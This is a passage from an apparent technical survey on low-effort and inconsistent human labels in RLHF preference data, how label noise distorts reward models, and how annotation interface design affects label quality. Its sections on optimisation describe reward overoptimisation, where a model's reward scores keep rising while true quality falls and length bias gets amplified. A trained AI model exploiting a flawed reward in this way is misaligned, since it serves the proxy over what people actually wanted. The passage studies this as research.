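Wu's 56.1% gives a second equation, in which the crowdworkers' effort rate, the participants' effort rate and the same one-sidedness term multiply to 0.122. Dividing this equation by the first gives an effort rate of 0.47 for Wu's participants. This estimate is fragile. With about 1,000 comparisons, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The estimate also assumes that the researchers, the crowdworkers and Wu's participants would all make the same choices when careful. There is good reason to doubt this, because only the crowdworkers had held the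 conversations themselves and knew what they had hoped to get from the model.

The lower limit of 0.68 for InstructGPT assumes that inattentive labellers choose at random. If they share a shortcut instead, agreement can rise as effort falls. Take pairs on which careful people split 60 to 40, and suppose the longer response is the better one half the time. Fully careful annotators agree on 52% of these pairs. If they choose the longer response without weighing the two on 30% of comparisons, agreement rises to 55%, and at 70% of comparisons it rises to 75%. Harvey and colleagues make the more general point that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. They also list five sources of annotation problems (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity), and a low agreement rate does not show which of them caused it.

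Having the same annotator repeat a comparison rules out differences in taste as a cause of inconsistent answers, but it doesn't distinguish inattention from non-attitudes. The largest published study of how often annotators contradict themselves has this limitation.

### Contradictory ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets in which the same person rated similar items. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the responses. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, to study disagreement about harm. Its 100 annotators each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Both datasets use ratings, so a large change in a score would not necessarily reverse a choice between two responses.

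The researchers represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and counted two prompts as similar if the closeness score between their lists was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair of similar prompts inconsistent if the same annotator's scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the usual change in an annotator's scores. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

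Many of these pairs are not evidence of unreliable judgement. Of the 136 in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator gave different scores to different answers to the same question, as a careful person often should. An appendix reports a much larger count for PRISM at the same threshold: 43,933 similar pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. That share stays between 54% and 55% whether the threshold is 0.6 or 1. If the pairs showed people contradicting themselves about the same content, the share should fall as the content became more alike.

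The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. On closer reading, Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in how harmful they were, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic detail. On those four, annotators gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score in about 106 cases. The first analysis counts these cases as inconsistent because the scores differ by more than 15 points, while the second counts them as consistent. Treating them as consistent in the first analysis too brings the 36% down to 20% or less.

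Such differences are to be expected, given how Li and colleagues made the dataset. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and kept at most two of them. The most similar prompts in the dataset are therefore probably versions of the same starting prompt that the model wrote to differ in harm.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Annotators' scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. The difference in wording may have mattered to careful readers, though, because the average rating was 15 points higher for the first version than for the second, and individual carelessness does not move ratings in the same direction. In a small follow-up survey, two of 15 participants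 (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to equivalent prompts.

The strictest test used 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator had scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt on different occasions. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. The researchers sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
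| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct explanation of geocaching rules, scored 89 and 15 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement, including not reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

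The table suggests that low effort explains little of the inconsistency, but the researchers assigned the explanations by looking at the content, and they acknowledge that they could not observe what the annotators were thinking. For example, they called the geocaching case a non-attitude because nothing in a correct factual answer could justify a 74-point swing. The swing is equally good evidence that the annotator did not read the answer on one of the two occasions. The 44 cases also cannot show how common low effort is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and did not analyse the repeats that people had scored alike.

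### Do inconsistent annotators judge more leniently?

The study's most striking claim is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings down. To measure inconsistency differently here, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from grouping the same person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the themes made no difference, and a low ratio means the person rated prompts on the same theme alike. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

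Low effort could conceivably produce this pattern without any difference in values, because random ratings average 50. If someone's careful ratings would average $m$ and they guess on a share $g$ of prompts, their average becomes

$$(1-g)\,m + 50g = m - g\,(m-50)$$

Guessing makes people look lenient only if careful ratings average more than 50. If that average is 60, the largest gap between two groups is 10 points, and that requires one group to guess on everything and the other on nothing. A gap of 13 requires a careful average above 63. For the 14 prompts in the seven similar pairs, the average rating was about 55.

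As a quality check, Li and colleagues included three plainly benign prompts, which received an average rating of 6.6. Even if every careful rating was 0, at most about 13% of the ratings on these prompts were guesses. If the less consistent half did all the guessing, up to about 26% of its ratings would be guesses, which would produce a gap of about 5 points when $m$ is 70 and about 1 point when $m$ is 55. This assumes people guess as often on obvious prompts as on difficult ones, which is doubtful, but random answering is still unlikely to account for most of the 13-point gap.

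Careless ratings that all err in the same direction could account for much more. If some annotators hurried through part of the task by clicking near 0, their average would fall and their ratings within each theme would vary more. The plainly harmful test prompts averaged 92, so at most 8% of ratings can have been careless zeros, or 16% of one half's ratings if they all came from that half of the annotators. If that half's careful ratings averaged 60, the zeros would lower its average by nearly 10 points. There is no direct evidence that anyone did this, but the published statistics do not rule it out, and Pew's approving respondents made the same kind of error.

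A low ratio also may not indicate good judgement. An annotator who enters 90 whenever the subject is self-harm will have more consistent ratings within that theme than one who reads closely and gives 15 to an academic question and 95 to a request for instructions. In a dataset made mostly from dangerous subjects, the first annotator will also tend to have the higher average rating. Some of the consistent, strict annotators may therefore be taking a shortcut.

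Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the inattention explanation by pointing to the annotators who passed attention checks and to how the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. Everyone in PluriHarms had passed, because Li and colleagues excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed any of three checks. Each check was an instruction to give a rating within a certain range. Someone guessing throughout would very rarely pass all three, so it is unlikely that many of the remaining 100 read nothing.

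But passing a trap question is weak evidence of careful answering. In the Pew study, 84% of bogus respondents passed a similar question and 87% passed a speed check. The median PluriHarms participant took 65 minutes to answer 60 questions about themselves and rate about 160 prompts, or roughly 17 seconds an item. That is enough time to read a sentence and react to it, but not to think for long about a borderline one.

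The link with content is weaker evidence than it seems, at least in PRISM. Eighteen of the 44 repeated items were greetings, thanks and the like, but these are also the messages people are most likely to type twice. Without knowing how many greetings people scored consistently, we cannot conclude that greetings cause inconsistency. The study makes a good case that some annotators had no settled opinion to give, but it does not show how much of the inconsistency this explains.

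There is also a problem with its best-known figure, that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The figure apparently adds two separate counts. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The sum is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but removing the inconsistent annotators changed only 17, or 11%.

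Even 11% would be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to come from the middle three of the 11 harm levels. A small change in the average can move a borderline prompt across the threshold. Working out how much of the 11% is due to inconsistency would also require knowing how many verdicts change when the annotators are split in half at random. The researchers leave open whether dropping the inconsistent half would improve a reward model.

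### Published noise ratios

Some papers give a single percentage for the noise in a dataset, which resembles the flip rate a buyer would want to know. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained such percentages for five datasets with Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors. Cleanlab flags examples where a trained classifier gives a high enough probability to a label other than the one in the dataset.

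| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Annotators scoring each response separately | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP | Votes by Reddit users on comments | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues describe the flagged labels as potentially noisy and mention inattention among the causes of noise. But the highest figure in the table is for a dataset that had no annotators, and tired people cannot explain the UltraFeedback figure either, because a language model supplied those labels.

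A classifier flags any label that it would not have predicted, whatever the reason. On pairs that split careful people 60 to 40, a classifier that always picked the majority choice would contradict 40% of careful labels. On HH-RLHF, the classifier also apparently had to predict whether a response had won without seeing the other one. Pan and colleagues train on single responses, and their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the public training set. When both responses in a pair are good, one must still be labeled "rejected", and that label looks like an error when the response is seen alone.

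A low ratio is no more reliable as a sign that annotators were careful. If every annotator always chose the longer response, a classifier could learn that rule and would flag almost nothing.

For HH-RLHF, the 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers provides a rough check on the 39% figure. If 39% of the labels really were the reverse of careful judgement, a careful researcher would match at most 61% of them, and fewer if careful people sometimes disagreed about which response was better. The observed rate is slightly higher than 61%, and careful people certainly do disagree about these conversations, so much of the 39% must be something other than careless labels.

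## What low-effort labels do to the trained model

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how annotators' random choices and shared shortcuts change a reward model's scores. Researchers have also deliberately corrupted labels to measure how well real models perform when trained on them.

### Coin-flips and shortcuts in the Bradley-Terry formula

Training a reward model amounts to running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards, from choices to scores. If response A beats response B with probability $P$, the score gap that fits is

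$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

In the earlier coin-flip example, guessing on 30% of comparisons cut A's share of the choices from 90% to 78%. This shrinks the score gap from 2.20 to 1.27, but A keeps the higher score.

Large gaps shrink the most. On a pair that splits careful people 60 to 40, the gap falls by about 30%, from 0.41 to 0.28, but a gap of 3 falls by half, to 1.50. The measured gap cannot exceed 1.73, because coin flips give even a terrible response 15% of the votes. A gap of 6 shrinks to 1.72, so direct comparisons hardly distinguish a bad response from a disastrous one.

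Coin-flips also make the better response harder to identify. They shrink its lead over an even split to 0.7 times its original size, and the number of labels needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of that lead. A developer therefore needs $1/0.7^2$ times as many labels, or about twice as many. For a pair that splits 60 to 40, identifying the majority preference at the usual 95% standard takes roughly 92 careful labels, or 192 with coin-flips mixed in. The factor is nearly four for a 90-to-10 pair, but such a pair requires only a handful of labels anyway.

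In the running example, 20,000 labels with an effort rate of 0.7 are worth about 9,800 careful ones on close pairs. If the buyer could find and delete the 6,000 coin-flips, 14,000 careful labels would remain, so the coin-flips make the dataset less useful than it would be without them.

If the inattentive annotators always choose the longer response and careful ones split evenly between equally good responses, the longer of two equally good responses wins $0.35 + 0.30$, or 65%, of comparisons. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.62 due to length alone. Buying more labels makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't remove it.

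A shorter response now needs the support of 71% of careful judges to win, and even one that 90% of them prefer leads by only 0.53 instead of 2.20. A reward model can also easily detect length in any text, so the bonus for length is likely to apply to responses that no annotator saw.

### An early experiment with reversed labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how label errors affect a trained language model. To control the errors, they needed labels they could treat as correct, so they trained a large reward model on human comparisons and used its scores as the truth. A smaller language model then generated eight responses to each prompt, the reward model labelled pairs of them, and the researchers corrupted up to half of those labels.

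They trained the smaller model on the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Finally, they counted how often the trained model's responses outscored the untrained version's. They did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users in dialogue.

At flip rates below 30%, each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, which annotators would produce if they guessed on nine comparisons out of ten, but it did harm at 50%.

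The inverse-square rule may explain why the decline steepens. A flip rate of ε multiplies a majority's lead by $1-2\epsilon$, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. That is 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, about 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A dataset of fixed size is more likely to have enough labels for the first increase than for the last.

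Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of labelling error, one that flipped labels at random and two that mostly flipped labels on pairs of similar quality. At the same flip rate, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that the harm depends on the rate of error rather than the type. But none of the three favoured a visible feature such as length, so the conclusion does not cover annotators who use such features as a shortcut.

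### Swapped labels in HH-RLHF

Wu, who also tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice, ran a similar experiment on reward models. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training comparisons in HH-RLHF, then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Both then scored 8,552 test comparisons whose labels Wu had left alone.

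Wu used two main measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. The reward margin is the average amount by which the chosen response leads. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the smaller model's margin, and the larger model's margin halved at 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy, which started at about 67%, barely moved at first:

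| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Comparisons on which the model disagreed with its clean version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The halved margin is less serious than it sounds. In the arithmetic above, a flip rate of 15% halves a gap of 3 but doesn't change which response ranks higher. A reward model should be less certain when its labels are less reliable, and halving every score would leave it choosing the same responses.

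The disagreements in the last column are better evidence of damage because in each one the model's preferred response changed. But two clean models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, and many of the disputed pairs are probably near-ties.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy measures only the net effect of these changes. When a spoiled model disagrees with its clean version, exactly one of them matches the test label. With 10% of labels swapped, the two models disagreed on 11.3% of comparisons and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of comparisons must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

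Errors in the test labels can make a loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a true fall of 10 points shows up as only 7. Developers often split one dataset into training and test comparisons, so carelessness that affected the training labels probably affected the test labels too.

Shared shortcuts are even worse, because they can lead a developer who picks the more accurate reward model to pick the one that learned the shortcut. In the earlier shortcut example, 60% of careful judges preferred the shorter response, but it won only 42% of the choices. On test comparisons with such labels, a reward model that always prefers the longer response is 58% accurate, while one that follows the careful majority is 42% accurate.

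### Errors on close pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by the gap between their scores. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact, but reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it in both models. The smaller model then disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 40% of test comparisons, almost as often as when it was trained on pure noise.

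This is a little surprising, since a wrong label on a lopsided pair moves the scores more than a wrong label on a close one. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. The rest of the data may also contain much more evidence against a wrong label when the difference is obvious than when it is subtle.

The finding matters because satisficing theory predicts the least effort on difficult comparisons. But Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, whereas people who guess reverse only half of theirs. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, the correct choice was still more likely than the wrong one on every pair, however close, which probably explains why they found no extra harm. To produce labels like Wu's, annotators would need a shortcut that consistently picks the worse of two similar responses.

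Wrong labels on pairs at the low end of the scale also did serious harm in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), although its results seem to contradict the previous study's. The 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made the reward model worse, and reversing their labels made it better. The researchers considered these labels incorrect to begin with, so reversing them corrected the data.

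### Growing reliance on length

Randomly swapping 10% or 30% of labels strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score in Wu's reward models, which the coin-flip model does not predict. The correlation was 0.16 with no swaps, 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30%. Wu's headline figure for 50% is 0.39, but that is a rank correlation, and the ordinary correlation at 50% was only 0.15.

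Wu swapped labels regardless of response length, so the swaps cannot have taught the models to prefer longer responses. More likely, noise obscures subtle signs of quality first, so the reward model relies on cruder ones such as length. Random labels may therefore make a model more biased even though they don't bias the data.

### Half the labels random

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found what looks like much greater tolerance of random labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose annotators recorded the strength of each preference on a seven-point scale, and replaced some labels with random points on that scale. When half the labels were random, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and from 65.4% to 62.9% on another test, RM-Bench.

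When half the labels are random, however, fewer than half are wrong, because some random labels are right by chance. A label drawn at random from a seven-point scale falls on the wrong side three times in seven and on the tie once in seven. With half the labels random, about 21% of all labels point the wrong way and 7% become ties. Counting a tie as half an error gives a flip rate of 25%, the same as flipping a coin on half the comparisons.

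The studies' most alarming figures also measure different things, margins in Wu and accuracy in Afsharrad and colleagues. Their accuracy results are much closer together. Pure guessing would score 50%, so the table shows what share of its accuracy above 50% each model lost at each flip rate. The last column comes from *Learning Where It Matters* by Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), who trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons.

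| Added flip rate | Wu's smaller model | HelpSteer2 model on RewardBench | HelpSteer2 model on RM-Bench | DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | | | 8% |
| 12.5% | | 11% | 0% | |
| 20% | 14% | | | 3% |
| 25% | | 25% | 16% | |
| 30% | 26% | | | 36% |
| 37.5% | | 35% | 37% | |
| 40% | | | | 47% |

The figures are rough. The DPO model lost less at 20% than at 10%, which must be chance. But the first three columns are consistent with one another and suggest that, with random errors at a flip rate of 25%, a reward model learns between a sixth and a quarter less than it otherwise would, insofar as learning can be measured by accuracy.

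These flip rates exclude errors already in the data. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong before any swapping. If so, swapping 16.3% of the labels brought the total error rate to about 25%, slightly less than the sum because some swaps corrected existing errors. The larger model's margin halved at a flip rate of 32.6%, which would correspond to a total error rate of about 37%.

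The losses also varied by category, which the averages don't show. With half the labels random, Afsharrad and colleagues saw RewardBench accuracy drop from 80% to 62% on reasoning and from 73% to 64% on difficult chat comparisons, but only from 90% to 88% on safety. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 86% to 89% on the easy comparisons and fell from 42% to 35% on the hard ones. A developer who looks only at easy comparisons could miss the damage.

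In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one point up or down the scale. This can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. Even when they moved every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, slightly higher than with clean labels. Small errors in the strength of a preference seem to matter far less than errors in its direction.

### Theory: when random errors wash out

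Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out mathematically when a model can learn the right preferences even though some labels are randomly reversed. They studied DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps, as in normal practice. Their simplified setting has two groups of prompts with opposite correct choices. The language model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere, and each group's points cluster around a different direction.

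If the clusters are tight and far apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new comparisons, provided that the flip rate stays below one half by a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the clusters are looser, the number of labels $N$ that keeps errors low grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2\,(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tight the clusters are. The second factor is the inverse-square rule again, and at a flip rate of 15% it comes to 2.04. The first means that halving the tightness of the clusters quadruples the number of labels. Noise and difficulty therefore multiply, and a developer who can tolerate careless labels on a clear-cut task may not be able to on a subtle one.

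Im and Li checked this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of statements, one testing for a desire to remove safety precautions and the other for willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. The model represented the two sides of the acausal-trade set more than three times as far apart as those of the safety set. Accuracy on the acausal-trade set held up to higher flip rates, while accuracy on the safety set soon declined in nearly a straight line.

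Real models may tolerate label noise better than theory predicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% differed from the noiseless choice. The trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, although the paper's theory predicted it only for larger numbers of comparisons. These errors are the mildest possible for a reward model, because they fall mostly on pairs of responses with similar rewards and follow the formula that its training assumes.

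Im and Li expect their result to hold when some comparisons are more error-prone than others, with the average flip rate in place of a fixed one. That is plausible if the errors have no pattern that the model can learn, but much less plausible if they come from a shortcut, which does leave such a pattern.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Cho and colleagues compared random errors with patterned ones. In one condition they reversed labels at random, and in the other they reversed the same share but selected pairs by length so that the data favoured shorter responses. The model was 63.3% accurate with no labels reversed.

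| Labels reversed | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, errors that favour shorter responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Patterned errors did more harm at every rate, and reversing 10% of labels by length left the model little better than chance. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, because the results in the last column don't get steadily worse as errors increase. But the comparison indicates that the pattern of errors matters as well as their rate, and it supports the suspicion that in the running example, a 12% flip rate from a shortcut is worse than a 15% flip rate from random guessing.

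Cho and colleagues trained their model to prefer shorter responses, whereas a careless annotator is more likely to choose longer ones. Wu's clean reward model already slightly favoured longer responses, which suggests that Anthropic's labels do too. A bias towards short responses conflicts with such labels and lowers accuracy on the test set. A bias towards long responses would partly agree with them, so the same test might show little damage even if the model were just as distorted.

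Accuracy can also be a poor guide to what a language model will write. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a program to select pairs by features such as length and predictability of wording, and reverse their labels. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured both its accuracy on clean comparisons and how often an AI judge preferred its responses to those from before training.

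On one dataset, HH_Golden, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the win rate fell from 87% to 34%. The model could still tell good responses from bad ones, but it wrote worse responses. The researchers link this fragility to HH_Golden's chosen and rejected responses coming from distinct sources. On UltraFeedback, whose labels are AI-generated, reversing 40% of labels lowered accuracy from 68% to 52%, close to guessing, while the win rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The AI judge may have its own biases, but either measure alone would have missed most of the effect on one of the datasets.

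### What optimisation adds

Optimising a language model against the reward model affects random and patterned errors differently. The usual method rewards high scores and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the odds of one response over another by

$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose the language model is equally likely to write either of two responses before training. The table shows how often it writes the favoured one afterwards, given the gaps calculated at the start of this section.

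| What the score gap reflects | Gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response, careful labels | 2.20 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Better response, 30% coin-flips | 1.27 | 78% | 93% | 100% |
| Longer but no better response, 30% shortcut | 0.62 | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |

Stronger optimisation makes up for random labels, because they shrink the reward gap between better and worse responses without reversing it. But it also amplifies the reward for length. Annotators chose the longer response as a shortcut on three comparisons in ten, and the language model learns to favour longer responses almost every time. Pan and colleagues similarly write that optimisation amplifies a reward model's errors rather than suppressing them.

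The table understates the harm from coin-flips, though, because it assumes that the reward model has enough data to estimate each gap exactly. With limited data, random errors make some scores too high and others too low, and optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high. In best-of-N selection, for example, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If 64 responses are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the winner's score will average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, with no gain in quality.

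Wu tested this with 200 prompts and up to 64 responses to each, scoring the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. When that model also made the picks, quality rose by 0.335 points on its own scale. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels increased and vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses grew. The 0.335-point gain is probably overstated, since the same model apparently made and scored the picks, but the other models' rising scores show why developers should not judge a reward model by the scores it gives its own picks.

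Too much optimisation can make responses worse while their scores keep rising, a problem known as overoptimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models as simulated annotators and found that label noise caused most of it. Without added noise, best-of-N selection kept improving as N increased. Of the label-flip rates tested (17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which overoptimisation appeared.

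Lower rates of label noise can still do harm. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise reduced the true quality achieved by every training method tested. In another of the paper's experiments, people's judgments of the responses showed that a standard reinforcement learning method had improved the language model after 79 steps but badly damaged it by step 158, even though the reward model's scores rose throughout.

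One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this worked with 25% and 35% label noise, and that at 25% performance stayed close to its best even after 10,000 training steps. The method presumably works because random errors differ between models and partly cancel. A bias towards longer answers would not cancel, since every model would learn it from the same labels.

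## Designing the comparison task to need less effort

Task difficulty is the only one of the three conditions that lead people to satisfice that a team can change before hiring anyone. Annotators will always have to read two responses, but a badly designed screen adds to their work. The RLHF Book calls the interface for preference data "more of an art than a science", since few people have studied how small changes to it affect the answers. Survey researchers have studied such changes for decades. Several experiments have tested their findings on people labelling tweets, but only a handful have tested them on people comparing model responses.

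### Wording and instructions

Survey designers aim for an eighth-grade reading level or lower. They also put definitions in the question itself, because respondents seldom open a link to find one. Eckman and colleagues expect both practices to help annotators but know of no research on either. They note that three questions on the InstructGPT labelling screen kept extra information behind links or pop-ups.

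*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) cites evidence that guidelines improve labels, so removing the instructions altogether would be a mistake. But annotators can rely too heavily on the examples in them. If every good response in a guide is a bulleted list, annotators can learn to pick bulleted lists instead of judging the content.

The wording of the question can also change which option people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short clips from a driving game, in which a car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. People can judge the clips by points collected or by the quality of the driving decisions, and the two standards sometimes favour different clips. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the standard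 the researchers wanted, though the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. Training people in a standard worked better, but the training for one standard did not carry over to a new domain, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.

These choices were about driving, and the study measured which standard people used, not how hard they tried. But annotators asked "Which response is better?" must also work out a standard for themselves, and they may skip that extra work. Putting a one-sentence definition of "better" beside the buttons takes almost no effort. Survey designers check whether people understand their questions by asking a few participants to think aloud before the main study, and a labelling team can test its definition the same way.

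### One question or several

When a survey asks people to tick everything that applies, many tick the first one or two suitable options and stop. Separate yes/no questions make them consider each option, although some people then say "yes" too readily.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this on labelling in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to one of five screen layouts for marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets, then trained language models on the labels from each layout. Accuracy in the table is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

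| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
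| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Splitting the questions across screens produced more hate speech and offensive language labels, and improved the models for offensive language by two to three points. It made no consistent difference to the models for hate speech, and Kern and colleagues do not consider any layout clearly superior. The test labels came from all five layouts, four of which split the questions, so the test may have favoured models trained on split-screen labels. But the offensive language model trained on one-screen labels did worst even when tested on one-screen labels, which suggests that those labels were poorer.

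Satisficing would explain this if annotators ticked one box and moved on. Alternatively, seeing the two categories together may have made annotators draw too fine a distinction between them. The hate-speech button came first in every version of the experiment.

Separate questions can also give annotators a way to save work. In an earlier experiment, described in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) had 1,007 people label 20 tweets. One version offered the categories together. A second asked about hate speech, then about offensive language only if the answer was "no". A third asked about offensive language, then about hate speech only if the answer was "yes". Kern and colleagues report that hate-speech labels rose from 41% in the first version to 47% in the second, where "yes" finished the tweet, and that the share of labels that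 were neither hateful nor offensive rose from about 19% in the first version to 27% in the third, where "no" finished it.

In both cases, the answer that let annotators skip a question became more common, which is consistent with motivated misreporting. Some annotators may instead have answered "no" to offensive language because they thought of hate speech as a separate category. Either way, a team can avoid the problem by making every answer lead to the same amount of work.

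Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two ways of judging pairs of responses. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate course, judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, with two annotators per pair. They rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and at another time chose A, B or neither. The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs when choosing, and their ratings implied the same answer on 54%. After correction for chance, agreement was almost identical for the two methods.

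A person's choice matched their own ratings on only 60% of pairs, so changing the format altered the labels about as much as changing the annotator did. Most of the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format didn't cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the pairs. But lapses of attention would also affect different pairs each time, and nobody in the study judged the same pairs twice in the same format, so the results don't separate the two explanations.

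A third way to divide the work is to break up the responses. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that splits each response into a list of short claims, fades those less relevant to the prompt, and links similar claims across the two responses. In a test with 160 people, the interface raised agreement with the published HH-RLHF labels by 4.7%, and by 6.4% when people were unsure of their answer. It also added 18 seconds to the average comparison, or 100 hours over the 20,000 labels of the running example. In a separate test with 36 people, fading helped participants focus on the important claims and linking made the comparison take less effort.

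A small gain in agreement can be worth the time. If a new screen raises agreement with a reference set from 60% to 65%, the margin over guessing grows from 10 points to 15, and by the inverse-square rule each label is worth 2.25 of the old ones. This holds only if annotators are judging better, and not just responding to the same surface features as the crowdworkers who made the reference labels. Annotators may also come to rely on the software's choice of which claims to fade. Shi and colleagues do not recommend the screen for judging tone, style or coherence, which are among the main reasons for using human comparisons.

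Breaking up the text is therefore worth trying for factual or task-based responses. Asking separately which response is more accurate, clearer and more complete might have the same benefit as splitting the tweet questions, but none of these experiments tested separate questions on comparisons. A hurried annotator could also click the same response for all three questions.

### Ties and degrees of preference

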